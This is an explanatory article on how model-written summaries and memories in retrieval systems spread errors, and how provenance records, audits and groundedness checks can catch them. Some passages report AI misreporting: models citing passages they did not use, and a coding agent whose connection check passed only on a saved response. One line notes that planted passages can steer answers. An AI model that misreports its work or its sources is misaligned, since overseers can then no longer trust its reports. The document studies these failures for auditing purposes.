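Flat handled the failed item itself well because the correction named it, but it let through most of the failing items further downstream. With Tether, the agent published 4 of the 1,364 failing downstream items and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Most of the checks it skipped were on items the failures hadn't affected.

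A-Mem and Graphiti look fairly safe, mainly because the agent didn't rely on either and rechecked most items. A-Mem's long notes mentioned the failed item in more than 99% of the relevant cases. Graphiti stores facts as relations between two things, so it had trouble with sentences such as "the key has been revoked", which mention only one. In 56 of 240 failures, it recorded no fact about the failed item. The agent relied more on Mem0 and published far more failing items as a result.

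The 62% figure for Flat also depends on the agent's instructions about reusing memory. In a smaller test on software alone, Flat's rate was 40.5% with no such instruction, 66.5% with the usual one, and 89.5% when the agent had to publish anything that memory showed as passing. Tether's rate stayed between 0% and 0.4%. Flat is a version of Tether without its main feature, so the comparison with Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti gives a better idea of how existing products would do.

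### Simpler remedies

Giving the models more context did not fully replace the links. When Wang and colleagues gave Flat's writer and reader models the entire memory, with no search, the agent still published 25% of the failing downstream items. The prompt contained whatever the writer model had recorded of the key, the library and the chain between them, but the reader model had to connect them.

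A cruder method marks every earlier pass as unsettled as soon as anything fails. This was as safe as Tether downstream, but it required 32% more checks because the agent had to verify items unrelated to the failure. The benchmark probably makes this method look better than it is, since failures in the benchmark arrive late and close together. In a company that gets a security notice every week, the agent would have to check nearly everything.

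In another test, the agent saw the records that each item depended on and was left to judge for itself. It ran slightly fewer checks, but the share of failing downstream items that it published rose from 0.3% to 2.6%, and its prompts were 55% longer.

Tether recalculates the "unsettled" marks at every reading. Saving them in the memory instead raised the share to 2.0%. The marks came from a program rather than a conversation, and they were correct when the program saved them. But the writer model read them during later updates, turned 53 of them back into passes, and became worse at recording the failures that users reported.

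### Where the links go missing

Tether can follow only the links it has, and longer chains are more likely to have a gap. If 10% of links are missing at random, a chain of three links has a gap 27% of the time. When the researchers deleted 10% of Tether's links at random, the agent published 10.5% of the failing downstream items.

In the main test, users described an item's dependencies in the same message that asked for its verification, and the writer model recorded almost all of them. Wang and colleagues then ran a smaller test in which some dependencies came up in a separate session:

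| When the user described the dependencies | Links recorded | Failing downstream items published |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the verification | 100% | 0.6% |
| Before the verification | 84% | 9.4% |
| After the verification | 66% | 22.1% |

The figure for dependencies that came up afterwards is uncertain because it rests on few settings, but the cause is clear. When the dependencies came first, the writer model recorded all 274 links whose descriptions were among the records it had retrieved, and none of the 52 whose descriptions weren't. The limited window that hides the revoked key from a reader model can also hide the key's relevance from a writer model. When the dependencies came last, the writer model often had the old verification record in view but didn't add the link to it.

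The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when the chain was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. The rates for A-Mem and Graphiti stayed at about 2% to 3% in this test, regardless of when the dependencies came up, because the agent checked more than 90% of items. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should still verify everything if it must avoid even one bad publication. When they instead told the agent to publish whatever memory showed as passing, the rates were 37% for A-Mem, 26% for Graphiti and 12% for Tether.

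Weaker writer models also lost links. Tether's rate was 30% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, as both writer and agent. About half of those errors involved a missing link, and in the rest, the model had never recorded the failure. It missed 22% of the failures that users mentioned only in passing, compared with 1.7% for GPT-6 Luna. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did much better, with a rate of 0.6%.

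Real security advisories caused a further problem, even for GPT-6 Luna. The researchers replayed 24 published advisories about Go software. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, Tether let through no failing downstream items, while Flat let through 62% of them. When the user pasted an advisory while asking for something else, the writer model usually didn't work out which stored versions fell within the advisory's range. Both memories then let through about two-thirds of the affected versions. Tether still stopped all the failing downstream items, but only because the store happened to mention newer versions. With the rule that uses those mentions turned off, Tether let through 54% of the downstream items.

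The rule about newer versions withdrew 9.6% of the passes that were still valid. A fresh check doesn't clear the mark, so the agent has to repeat the check every time it needs the item.

### What this would take for Pump 7

In these tests, Wang and colleagues used only dependencies that were stated outright, but in the Pump 7 case the writer model would have to infer one. The memo gives a vibration figure without naming the sensor. The fact that VS-12 is mounted on Pump 7 may appear only in an equipment list written years earlier, so this resembles the cases in which the dependencies came first. A model that summarises the memo alone can record that "Pump 7 failed" came from the memo, but not that the statement depends on VS-12. A developer could fix this by giving the writer model the equipment list along with the memo, or by having a program add the sensor's name from the list.

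Tether also relies on a tool that gives a definite answer. When it withdraws a library's pass, the agent runs the check again. Nobody can go back and measure Pump 7's vibration on 3 March, and the crew has since replaced the bearing. After the technician's note, the index can at best stop returning "Pump 7 failed" as a finding and give the reader model the memo and the sensor note together. The manager would then learn that the crew shut the pump down because of a reading nobody now trusts. A model could rewrite the summary from the same two documents if the index links them.

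## What automatic checks and human auditors can miss

Until someone links the sensor note to the summary, "Pump 7 failed on 3 March" stays in the index, and an answer that repeats it will probably pass the usual quality check. Developers often have a second model score answers for groundedness. The scoring model compares each answer with the passages the search returned, so it can't detect an error those passages contain.

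### How a groundedness score works

RAGAS, a common evaluation toolkit, scores answers in two steps, as *GSAR* (2026) describes. A model splits the answer into separate statements, then judges which of them the retrieved passages support. The score is

groundedness = supported statements / all statements

Suppose a technician asks what happened to Pump 7, and the reader model answers, "Pump 7 failed on 3 March because of a worn bearing, and the crew replaced the bearing on 5 March." The score depends on whether the search returned the original memo or a false summary with the same content as the answer:

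| Statement in the answer | Does the memo support it? | Does the false summary support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pump 7 failed on 3 March | No | Yes |
| A worn bearing caused the failure | No | Yes |
| The crew replaced the bearing on 5 March | Yes | Yes |
| Groundedness | 33% | 100% |

The score can penalise a better answer. A cautious reader model given the false summary might reply that the cause is uncertain. That answer is closer to the memo, but it would score 0% because the summary doesn't support it.

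The metric is working as intended here. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) defines faithfulness, another name for groundedness, strictly by the retrieved text, not outside knowledge. The score is good at catching a reader model that invents things. A high score also ties the answer to something from outside the system if the index holds only source text, but if the index includes derived text, the score may only show that two models agree.

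*GSAR* criticizes existing scores for giving all supporting evidence equal weight, so that a value a tool has verified counts no more than general domain knowledge. The same criticism applies to giving derived text as much weight as source text. A score that separated them could show that the false summary supports three statements and source text supports one.

Some versions of the score are even weaker. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers written without retrieved passages scored 0.978 out of 1 for faithfulness, higher than any answers written with them. The toolkit, DeepEval, counted only contradictions of the passages against an answer, and these answers had no passages to contradict. Under that rule, the worn bearing could pass even when checked against the memo, because the memo doesn't rule it out.

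Groundedness also doesn't measure omissions. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, points out that a model that says almost nothing can get a near-perfect score. "The crew replaced the bearing on 5 March" would score 100% as an account of what happened to Pump 7, although it leaves out the shutdown and the vibration. Santillana measured such gaps using Formula 1 racing data, for which a program can list every fact that mattered to a decision, but few document collections come with such a list.

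### Tests with false or outdated passages

No published study appears to have tested groundedness scores on answers drawn from false stored summaries. Experiments with misleading passages tend to evaluate the answers rather than the groundedness scores. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), for example, measures how often the passages make a model abandon an answer it would have got right.

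The closest evidence comes from outdated and newly changed tax law. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested 11 models on 209 questions about amounts in the French tax code on particular dates. The models answered 2.7% of the questions correctly when they could retrieve only the current text, and 98.3% when they had an index of every version. The first figure is low partly because the researchers kept almost only questions whose answers don't appear in the current text.

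Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, reanalysed the 2,027 wrong answers that the models gave with only the current text. In 72.8% of them, the amount appeared in the text the model had retrieved, so a checker that looked for it there would find it. This is only a rough guide to how many wrong answers would pass a groundedness test, because an amount can appear in a law without supporting the answer, and neither study ran such a test. The retrieved text was also genuine law that didn't apply on the date in question, not a model's summary.

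In another experiment, Feng put a single reference entry before questions about Medicaid, an American public health programme. The entry's value came from another state or an earlier year, and seven open models repeated it in 90.2% of their answers. A reader model that follows its passages this closely will usually get a high groundedness score, whether the passages are right or wrong. An attacker can exploit this by planting false entries, and *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) cites work in which a few crafted passages steered a system's answers.

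A developer could ask the judge whether an answer is true, rather than whether the passages support it. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) had people label whether each sentence of a search engine's answers was faithful to the source documents and whether it was correct. One faithful but incorrect sentence repeated a document's claim that a seller who fails to deliver owes three to ten times the price. The annotator found that the law sets no such multiple. Ma and colleagues don't report how many sentences were faithful but incorrect.

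They then trained a model to judge faithfulness first and truth second. Its F1 score for finding incorrect sentences was 0.34, compared with 0.32 for the best alternative. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. The method also relies on what the judge model learned in training, and no judge model was trained on information about Pump 7.

A judge model's prior knowledge can also cause mistakes. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that models often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. Cymbler and colleagues scored answers with fixed rules because a model might accept an outdated tax rate from its training data. Similarly, a judge that associates vibration with worn bearings could accept that explanation even when it is given the memo.

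Showing the judge the retrieved passages may make it worse at spotting false claims. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 recognised 96.0% of a set of false claims as misinformation, but only 63.6% when the researchers supplied evidence fabricated with their method.

It would be better to check a summary when a model writes it, while the source is still available. *MEMOIR* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, includes two prompts for this. One instructs a model to check whether the original entries support everything in a digest, and the other instructs it to search hard for a fabrication. The first prompt allows anything "directly inferable" from the entries, which could let a plausible inference through. The check also compares the digest only with stored memory entries, so a faithful digest of a wrong entry will pass.

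### Where citations lead

A citation lets a person check an answer without relying on a judge, but only if it leads to the original text. If the answer about the worn bearing links to the false summary, a technician who follows the link will find the same claim in nearly the same words and will probably stop there. If it links instead to the memo that the summary came from, the citation will look worse, because the memo doesn't mention wear, but the technician will be able to see that the claim is unsupported.

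Citations to original pages are often wrong too. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 Stack Exchange questions to ten models with web search and checked 761,495 of the resulting citations. A judge model, which largely agreed with human annotators, classified 30.6% as seriously misrepresenting the cited page. Some of these were also among the 27.1% that led to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question.

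Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations but chose unsuitable ones in only 8.0%, while a Claude Haiku model had rates of 12.3% and 30.1%. The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited pages, and web search differs from search in a private index. But a company could use their test of whether sources are suitable, and treat a model-written summary as an unsuitable source for the cause of a breakdown.

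Models sometimes cite pages they have barely read. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave models the same search results and found that, depending on the model, they answered between 2.6% and 76.0% of questions from the short extracts in the results, without opening a page. When an answer was out of date, 27 of 33 citations misrepresented their source, compared with 6 of 694 when the answer was current. Someone who checked only a sample of correct answers would conclude that the citations were reliable.

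### Cited but unused

A citation can also lead to a source that supports the claim but played no part in producing it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens. They gave models questions from a standard dataset, each with five retrieved passages, and looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They then replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had answered from memory.

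One study tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from the model's memory. The rate generally rose with size among the Qwen models, and Llama had the highest rate. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages.

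These rates depend on how implausible the false number is. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the researchers moved a date by two to five years and 17.6% when they moved it by more than a century. In about a quarter of that model's records, the output included the false number, the number the model had memorized, and a note that the source looked wrong.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect the remembered claims without editing the passages and asking the model again. They first tested programs that judge whether a passage entails a claim, but these did no better than chance. They think this is because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with what it has written.

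This explanation fits ordinary use, where a model's memory and the passages usually agree. It fits the experiment less well, because the edited passages no longer contained the remembered number. A good checker should have noticed, for example, that the answer gave 1982 and the passage gave 2010, so the poor result probably reflects weak checkers. A stronger checker might catch these contradictions but would still find no contradiction when memory and passage agree.

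A better clue came from the probability that the model assigned to the number itself. For a number *v*, the researchers compared this probability with and without the passages:

change = log p(v | question, passages) − log p(v | question)

Suppose a model gives one year a probability of 90% without any passages and another year only 5%. With passages that state both years in the prompt, it might give each a probability of 98%, so these probabilities no longer show which year the model could have produced from memory. On five of the six models, probabilities measured with the passages present did no better than chance at identifying remembered claims. Comparing probabilities with and without the passages ranked a remembered claim as more suspicious than a claim from the passages about 77% of the time on average across the six models, versus 50% by chance.

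Even this comparison mostly measures what the model knew, not what it used. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the number unaided for 220 claims, but it still followed the edited passage for 191 of them. The detector was also too imprecise to use for warnings. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed case, warnings are worthwhile only when more than half of them are right, and the detector's best precision was 45%.

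The models are small and old, and the method needs token probabilities that aren't available from leading commercial models. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports a related problem in frontier models, whose answers to scientific questions matched the reference answers better because the models drew on memory rather than the retrieved text.

Derived text makes it harder to tell whether a model used the text it was given. If one model writes the summaries and later answers from them, a summary may contain the same guess that the model would make unaided. The answer and the summary will then agree even if the model ignored the summary, so a person can't tell from comparing them whether it did. Editing the source can still expose the guess when the summary is written. A developer could change the memo's 9 mm/s to 19 and see which figure appears in the summary. *Harmful Factuality* used a similar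 test with swapped names.

### What an auditor loses without the originals

Suppose the company keeps the false summary and throws the memo away to save space. An auditor can no longer find out who reported the worn bearing, or that nobody did. If the company makes a warranty claim, the bearing's supplier can't contest it by showing that the memo never mentioned wear. An engineer who doubts the summary can delete the cause it gives, but can't restore the vibration reading it left out.

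Deletion also becomes unreliable. If the technician who wrote the memo asks the company to remove everything based on it, somebody has to guess which summaries, wiki pages and agent memories drew on the memo. A search for "Pump 7" would miss the advice to keep a spare pump.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, describes a similar risk on a much larger scale. It warns that human review of AI agents' work could become obsolete, and that agents acting as archivists could influence which knowledge people can still find and read. It argues that people should be able to test such agents' claims and calls for technical systems that record provenance. The warnings are predictions about future agents, but a writer model already limits what people can find when it drops the vibration reading from the only surviving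 record.

Keeping the originals is of limited use if the system rarely shows them. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined NEMORI, an agent memory that retains nearly all of the original conversations. Its prompt to the reader model included every message needed for the answer, word for word, for only 16.2% of test questions. It still answered 80.7% correctly with Claude Opus 4.5, so model-written memories were often good enough. But someone checking its prompts could seldom have confirmed an answer from the original words.

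Li and colleagues' system searches the original messages as well as the memories and attaches a quotation to each piece of evidence. It showed all the necessary messages for 91.7% of questions and answered 91.4% correctly. A program checks that each quotation matches its source, but the researchers note that a match doesn't show that the quotation entails the claim beside it.

### Overseeing more than anyone can read

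Auditors can't read all the original records instead of summaries, because there are too many. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026), a study of coding agents, used records of real sessions that averaged about 54,000 tokens. One such record would take nearly three hours to read at an ordinary speed. A summary that points an auditor to the five minutes of reading that matter makes oversight possible.

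The study tested how well eight models could point out what needed checking. In the first test, the researchers deleted requirements from a software project's description, and the model had to identify them from the code. In the second, they changed what the code did without making its existing tests fail. The third used 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The model saw only the record up to that point and had to identify the decision that needed checking.

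Each model worked once from the original material and once with a graph of it. To build the graph, a program cuts the material into pieces, keeps each piece's exact words and location, and links pieces that belong to the same activity. No language model takes part, so the graph adds no derived text. The table gives the range of scores across the eight models, where 1 is perfect:

| Test | Task | Original material | With the graph |
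|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted requirements | Find the relevant code | 0.17–0.50 | 0.36–0.60 |
| Deleted requirements | Identify what is missing | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| Changed code | Find the changed lines | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| Changed code | Explain the change | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| Real sessions | Cite at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |
| Real sessions | Identify the decision | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

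Even with the graph, the best models cited none of the expected evidence in 39% of real sessions. For three of the models, the average share of sessions with at least one correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The graph raised the share for the longest third by 11 percentage points.

With the graph, GPT-5.6 Sol got better at finding changed lines (its score rose from 0.46 to 0.67) but not at explaining the changes (its score stayed at 0.60). An auditor therefore still has to read the extract, because the explanation can be wrong even when the extract is right.

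Sun and colleagues tested models, not human auditors, so their results don't show whether the graph helps people make better decisions. They also didn't compare the graph with written summaries. They did try it in five research tasks, where a coding agent revealed problems it had otherwise left unmentioned. In one task, a check of a connection to an outside service had passed only because the program reused a saved response. A summary reading "connection check passed" would have been accurate, but only the underlying record could show that nobody had tested the live connection.

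A company that uses summaries for oversight therefore has to keep the original text and link each derived statement to the passage behind it. Searching for the passage later is a poor substitute. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), judge models of three sizes detected unfaithful text better with the exact recorded source than with search results. The F1 score rose by only 0.02 to 0.06, but in a mixed index a new search might also return another summary instead of the memo.

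The company also needs a record of what the reader model received and what the index contained at the time. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, uses such records to check whether documents were current on the date of a decision and whether the user had permission to see them. If a check is inconclusive, the toolkit reports the result as unknown.

An auditor can use these records to check a sample of statements against their sources. If 150 randomly chosen statements all match, the true error rate is probably below 2%. That sample would miss facts that the summaries left out, so the auditor should also pick some original passages at random and check whether the summaries preserve what matters in them.

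## How to record where a stored statement came from

An auditor can compare "Pump 7 failed on 3 March" with its source only if the index records the source. This is easy to record when a model writes the statement, because the source memo is still in the prompt. Years later, nobody may be able to identify the source, as biologists found with their protein labels.

### A record for one statement

Suppose the writer model had the Pump 7 memo and the plant's equipment list, which shows that sensor VS-12 is on Pump 7. The record for its statement might look like this:

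| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Text | "Pump 7 failed on 3 March" |
| Type | Plausible inference |
| Span pointer | Memo, version 1, characters 1–62: "Pump 7 was shut down on 3 March after vibration passed 9 mm/s." |
| Parents | Memo, version 1; equipment list, version 6 |
| Writer | The model's name and exact version, and the prompt |
| Times | Event: 3 March. Written: 2 April, 09:14 |
| Check | Not entailed by the span (with the checker's name and version, and the date) |

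A stored statement's type can be quotation, summary, entailment, plausible inference or question, and it indicates how the statement could be wrong. A quotation has to match its source word for word, a summary can omit something important, and a plausible inference can be false even if every source is true. A question asserts nothing, but its presuppositions may need their own records.

The span pointer identifies the words said to support the statement. It includes the memo's version because an edit could change the text at characters 1–62. If the record also stores the original words, a program can detect the change.

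A statement's parents are all the items the model used, including those that don't support the statement. The equipment list isn't evidence that the pump failed, but it connects the statement to sensor VS-12, so a program can find the statement if someone reports the sensor as faulty.

Developers often record the writer model too loosely. Bako and colleagues built Airbnb's wiki pages with GPT-4.1, a name that can refer to different versions over time. They didn't fix the version and can no longer tell which one they used. If a version turns out to make a particular mistake, a company needs the writer model field to find everything that version wrote.

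The record has two times because a summary written in April could otherwise look like a report of a second failure that month. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) makes this distinction for personal diaries and also separates the person who vouches for a record from the person it quotes. If a technician writes "The supplier said the bearing was defective", the company has the technician's word for that, not the supplier's.

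### Counting root sources

Parent links let a program trace any statement back to its root sources. Alpay and Alpay give a recursive rule for an item *r*:

Roots(r) = {r}, if *r* has no parents

Roots(r) = Roots(p₁) ∪ … ∪ Roots(pₙ), if its parents are *p₁* to *pₙ*

The symbol ∪ merges sets and drops duplicates. If a model writes five summaries of memo *M*, each has the root set {M}, and merging the five sets still gives {M}, so the summaries have one root source. If an agent writes a lesson from all five, its root set is also {M}. If the lesson also draws on the inspector's note *N*, its root set is {M, N}.

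A program should use these sets to find statements that share a source, not to score how well supported a statement is. "Pump 7 failed on 3 March" has two roots, but only the memo is evidence about the pump's condition. Separate roots can also be wrong for the same reason. If two technicians each copy a reading from VS-12 into a memo, the memos are separate roots, but a fault in that sensor makes both wrong. Alpay and Alpay describe the rule as a form of accounting, not a test of independence.

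The rule counts an item with no recorded parents as its own root, so if one of the five summaries loses its link to the memo, the count rises from one to two and poor record-keeping looks like extra evidence. A safer version would let only source text be a root and give derived text without recorded parents the root "unknown". It could also list the writer model as a parent of anything the model added from training. Five summaries that blame a worn bearing would then have the roots {M, model}, and an auditor would know to check whether the bearing claim came from the memo or the model.

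Parent links must also never form a loop, or the program would follow them forever. A loop can form in a wiki if page A draws on page B and a later edit of B draws on A. Giving every version of a page its own record prevents loops, since a version can only draw on versions that already exist.

### What influenced a statement and what supports it

Developers can record this information using the general provenance vocabulary in *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. The vocabulary has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as the memo or the statement. An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as the run in which the model read the memo and wrote the statement. An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility, such as the writer model or the company that runs it.

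Standard relations connect the memo, the run and the statement. The run "used" the memo, the statement "was generated by" the run, and the statement "was derived from" the memo. Recording the run separately saves space, because 200 statements from the same run can all point to one record of the model, the prompt and the time.

PROV has names for a few kinds of derivation, including quotation and revision. It has no names for entailment or plausible inference, but developers can add their own. It also has a relation called invalidation, which records when an entity stopped being valid. After the technician's note about VS-12, the company could mark "Pump 7 failed" as invalid from May, and an auditor could still see what the index contained in April.

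The standard deliberately leaves open when one thing counts as derived from another. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from the paint even though the painter used it. Similarly, the equipment list may be in a model's prompt without affecting the output. A program can log everything in the prompt, but it can't easily determine which parts affected the output. Listing the whole prompt as parents is the cautious choice, but if the prompt contains fifty memos, every statement would be linked to all fifty.

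A source can influence a statement without supporting it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to trace what AI agents do, point out that a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. They treat a claim with a recorded derivation but no recorded support as a separate kind of failure, the "attributable hallucination". "Pump 7 failed because of a worn bearing" is an example, since it derives from a memo that doesn't support it. A single "source" field would not distinguish derivation from support. In the Pump 7 record, the parents show what the statement derives from, the span pointer shows what is supposed to support it, and the check shows whether it does.

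### What each design guarantees

Designers of retrieval and memory systems use provenance in several ways, which they can combine:

| Rule | What a program can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations must come from source text | The quoted words are in the source | The quotation doesn't support the advice beside it |
| Every stored claim must have a span pointer | Each claim leads to some source text | That text doesn't support the claim |
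| A checker compares each claim with its span before storage | Each claim passed the check | The checker was wrong |
| The sources stay unchanged | Someone can correct or rebuild the derived text | Nobody notices that it is wrong |

**Quotations from source text.** Airbnb's system searches model-written pages but quotes only the original articles. In the test on 132 cases, it produced 1,769 quotations, and all of them passed the program that checks the wording. 99.7% matched their articles exactly, and the rest differed only in using a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one, or the reverse, which the program allows. Bako and colleagues didn't log rejections, so we don't know how often the model submitted an altered quotation.

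In one of those cases, the customer's problem could have been at either of two stages, and the model wrote guidance for the wrong one. Every quotation in the guidance was genuine, so the check can't prevent this kind of mistake.

The design limits the harm that model-written pages can do, but their benefit is uncertain. The quotations were sufficient in 110 cases when the system used the pages and in 103 when it searched the articles directly, a difference that could be due to chance. The system took about 90 seconds per case, compared with 8 or 9 for the company's existing assistant. The model's reading and writing took up nearly all of the 90 seconds.

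**Pointers for every claim.** Jin and colleagues apply a stricter rule to agents' memories. Their system, MEMIR, stores the exact words of conversations as spans. A model then writes cues, such as names and dates, which help with searching, and claims, which are the only items that count as facts. Each cue or claim *x* must satisfy

∅ ≠ supp(x) ⊆ S

where supp(x) is the set of spans that *x* points to and *S* is the set of all spans. In other words, every item needs at least one pointer, and its pointers must lead to original words rather than to other model-written text. When a search matches a span or a cue, the program finds the claims linked to it and gives the reader model those claims with their evidence.

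On BEAM-100K, a test of 400 questions about 20 very long conversations, MEMIR scored 48.3 out of 100 and the next best system, SimpleMem, scored 40.7. MEMIR's lead was largest on questions that a system should decline to answer (37.5 against 25.0 for the runner-up) and on contradictory statements (32.3 against 20.6). On another test, LoCoMo, it did worse than several rivals on questions that require combining facts. With GPT-4.1-mini, a judge model gave it 70.2 on these questions and gave the leader, NEMORI, 74.8. Jin and colleagues say that answering such questions still depends on how well the reader model reasons.

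These scores measure answers, so they don't show how many claims follow from the spans they point to. MEMIR's rule requires only that a pointer exists. "Pump 7 failed because of a worn bearing" would count as a fact if it pointed to the memo's sentence about replacing the bearing. EAL-Bench's structured memories had the same weakness, since some false permissions cited the right manager.

MEMIR also discards any search result that has no linked claim. If the writer model wrote no claim about a sentence, a search can match that sentence but the reader model won't receive it. M-RAG, the system by Sun and colleagues that separates keys from values, has a safeguard against such gaps. It calculates

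coverage = paragraphs with at least one pointer / all paragraphs

If coverage is too low, the model tries again before the program falls back on the original wording. But coverage also counts pointers rather than content. The Pump 7 memo is a single paragraph, so a record that mentioned only the new bearing would have 100% coverage and still leave out the vibration.

In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) apply a similar rule to answers, which may cite only items the reader model has opened. They conclude that this makes fabrication structurally impossible. But their definition also requires the cited items to support every claim in the answer, and restricting what a model can cite doesn't enforce that. For example, a model could open the memo, cite it and still blame a worn bearing without any support from the memo.

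Before the program stores a claim, a checker has to compare it with its source span to see whether the span supports it. The span must include everything needed to judge the claim, such as the earlier sentence that names the pump. The program can then store an entailed claim as a fact and a plausible one as an inference, and set aside a claim with no support.

Suppose that 50 of a writer model's 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 80% of those but also rejects 5% of the good claims. The index would then contain 10 unsupported claims and about 902 good ones, so the error rate would fall from 5% to about 1.1%. But more than half of the 88 or so rejected claims would be good, so it would be better to keep the rejected claims and mark them as having failed the check. A person or a stronger model could then review them.

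Those rates are invented, and real ones would depend on the checker, which may share some of the writer model's errors. There is also no standard way to measure the result. Wang and colleagues catalogued benchmarks in their survey and found none that tests a complete chain of provenance.

Agent Zero Memory keeps the original conversations and files searchable beside its model-written timeline, and it records a correction as a new event instead of replacing an old one. If the writer model missed something, the system can still find it in the original. Zhu and Wu contrast this with Memobase, which they say deletes messages after processing them, and Mem0, which they say overwrites old facts. Both researchers work at Zero Labs, which developed Agent Zero Memory, so their account of these rivals needs independent confirmation.

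The original may also be an image. *Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose record of a backpack's changing price links to separate facts, which link to the conversations and product photos they came from. If the user later asks about the main zipper, the agent can look at the photo, even if nobody described the zipper at the time. Similarly, a photo of Pump 7's old bearing might show whether the bearing was worn.

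### Getting the type right

The type field helps only if it is accurate, and models often choose the wrong type. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to label each sentence of its answer as it writes. Each label gives a source document, a sentence in it, and one of three relations (quotation, compression or inference). For "Vibration passed 8 mm/s", the right label would be (memo, sentence 1, inference).

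A label counts as correct only if all three parts match, so (memo, sentence 1, quotation) would count as incorrect. On this measure, GenProve had an F1 score of 51.2 out of 100. The best of 14 other models, GLM-4.5, scored 44.6, and GPT-5 scored 17.9. When only the document had to match, GenProve scored 92.4, so it usually found the right document but often got the sentence or the relation wrong. The models generally did much better on quotations than on inferences.

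The comparison favours GenProve, which was trained on about 17,800 examples from the same dataset, while the other models were given only instructions and are now old. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on the writer model's own label to decide whether a statement counts as a fact.

The three labels don't quite suit an index either. Wei and colleagues count a close paraphrase as a quotation, so a program that checks for exact words would reject some of their quotations. They define an inference as a conclusion that the source logically supports, which leaves no label for the worn bearing. They dropped an earlier category, "other", because they found it rare and ambiguous. An index needs such a category for a model's unsupported additions.

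A program can identify exact quotations by comparing text, without a model. It could label every other statement a plausible inference at first, and change the label to entailment only after a check. This would sometimes make a model that reads the statement too cautious about something true, but that is a smaller error than treating a guess as a fact.

### What complete records cost

Finding out which parents influenced a statement can take many model runs. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) estimate each document's influence on an answer by removing that document and having the model answer again. With ten documents, that takes eleven runs per question, or about 81,000 for the 7,405 questions in their test. They turned this step off for the full test and used it only on selected examples.

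In one example, a cited document had little influence on the model's output, while seven uncited documents changed it. But the researchers generally set the threshold so that about half of the documents would count as influential, which makes the number seven less striking. A company could still use the method on a few important statements, such as the cause of a breakdown, by having the model rewrite each statement several times, leaving out a different parent each time.

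Writing structured memories costs money too. Zhu and Wu report that Zep, a memory system that builds a knowledge graph, needed more than 600,000 tokens to process one conversation from LoCoMo. They attribute the figure to an "independent evaluation", but their sentence doesn't mention that the paper they cite introduced Mem0, a competing product.

A company may also want to protect the records from tampering. Alpay and Alpay propose a cryptographic signature that covers every field, so nobody can change a statement's type or parents without detection. They also prove that a signature can't establish truth, since someone can sign a false record as easily as a true one. A signature also can't show that the writer listed every parent.

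### Conventions in other fields

Biologists, intelligence analysts and data protection officials already have conventions for separating what someone observed from what someone inferred. The most detailed is in biology. The Gene Ontology project describes what genes do in a standard vocabulary, and each of its annotations has a code for the evidence behind it. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six categories. Some have close equivalents at the factory:

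| Kind of evidence | Meaning in the Gene Ontology | A factory equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assay (IDA) | An experiment tested the gene's product directly | An inspector examined the bearing |
| Sequence or structural similarity (ISS) | The gene resembles another | Pump 8 is the same make as Pump 7 |
| Author statement | The cited paper makes the claim | A maintenance report gives a cause |
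| Electronic annotation (IEA) | Software assigned it without manual review | A model wrote it and nobody checked |

The category for author statements addresses problems like the one with the *E. coli* enzyme, where databases cited a paper that named a reaction without testing it. If the databases had used the "author statement" code, readers would have known that the paper might contain no experiment.

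The Alliance of Genome Resources' *Evidence codes* explains that users can filter annotations by evidence code, for example to see only computational ones. But a code records an annotation's source, not its quality. *Quality of computationally inferred gene ontology annotations* found that electronic annotations had become about as reliable as those curators inferred from evidence other than experiments in the primary literature. A company that hid every model-written statement might therefore lose many good ones.

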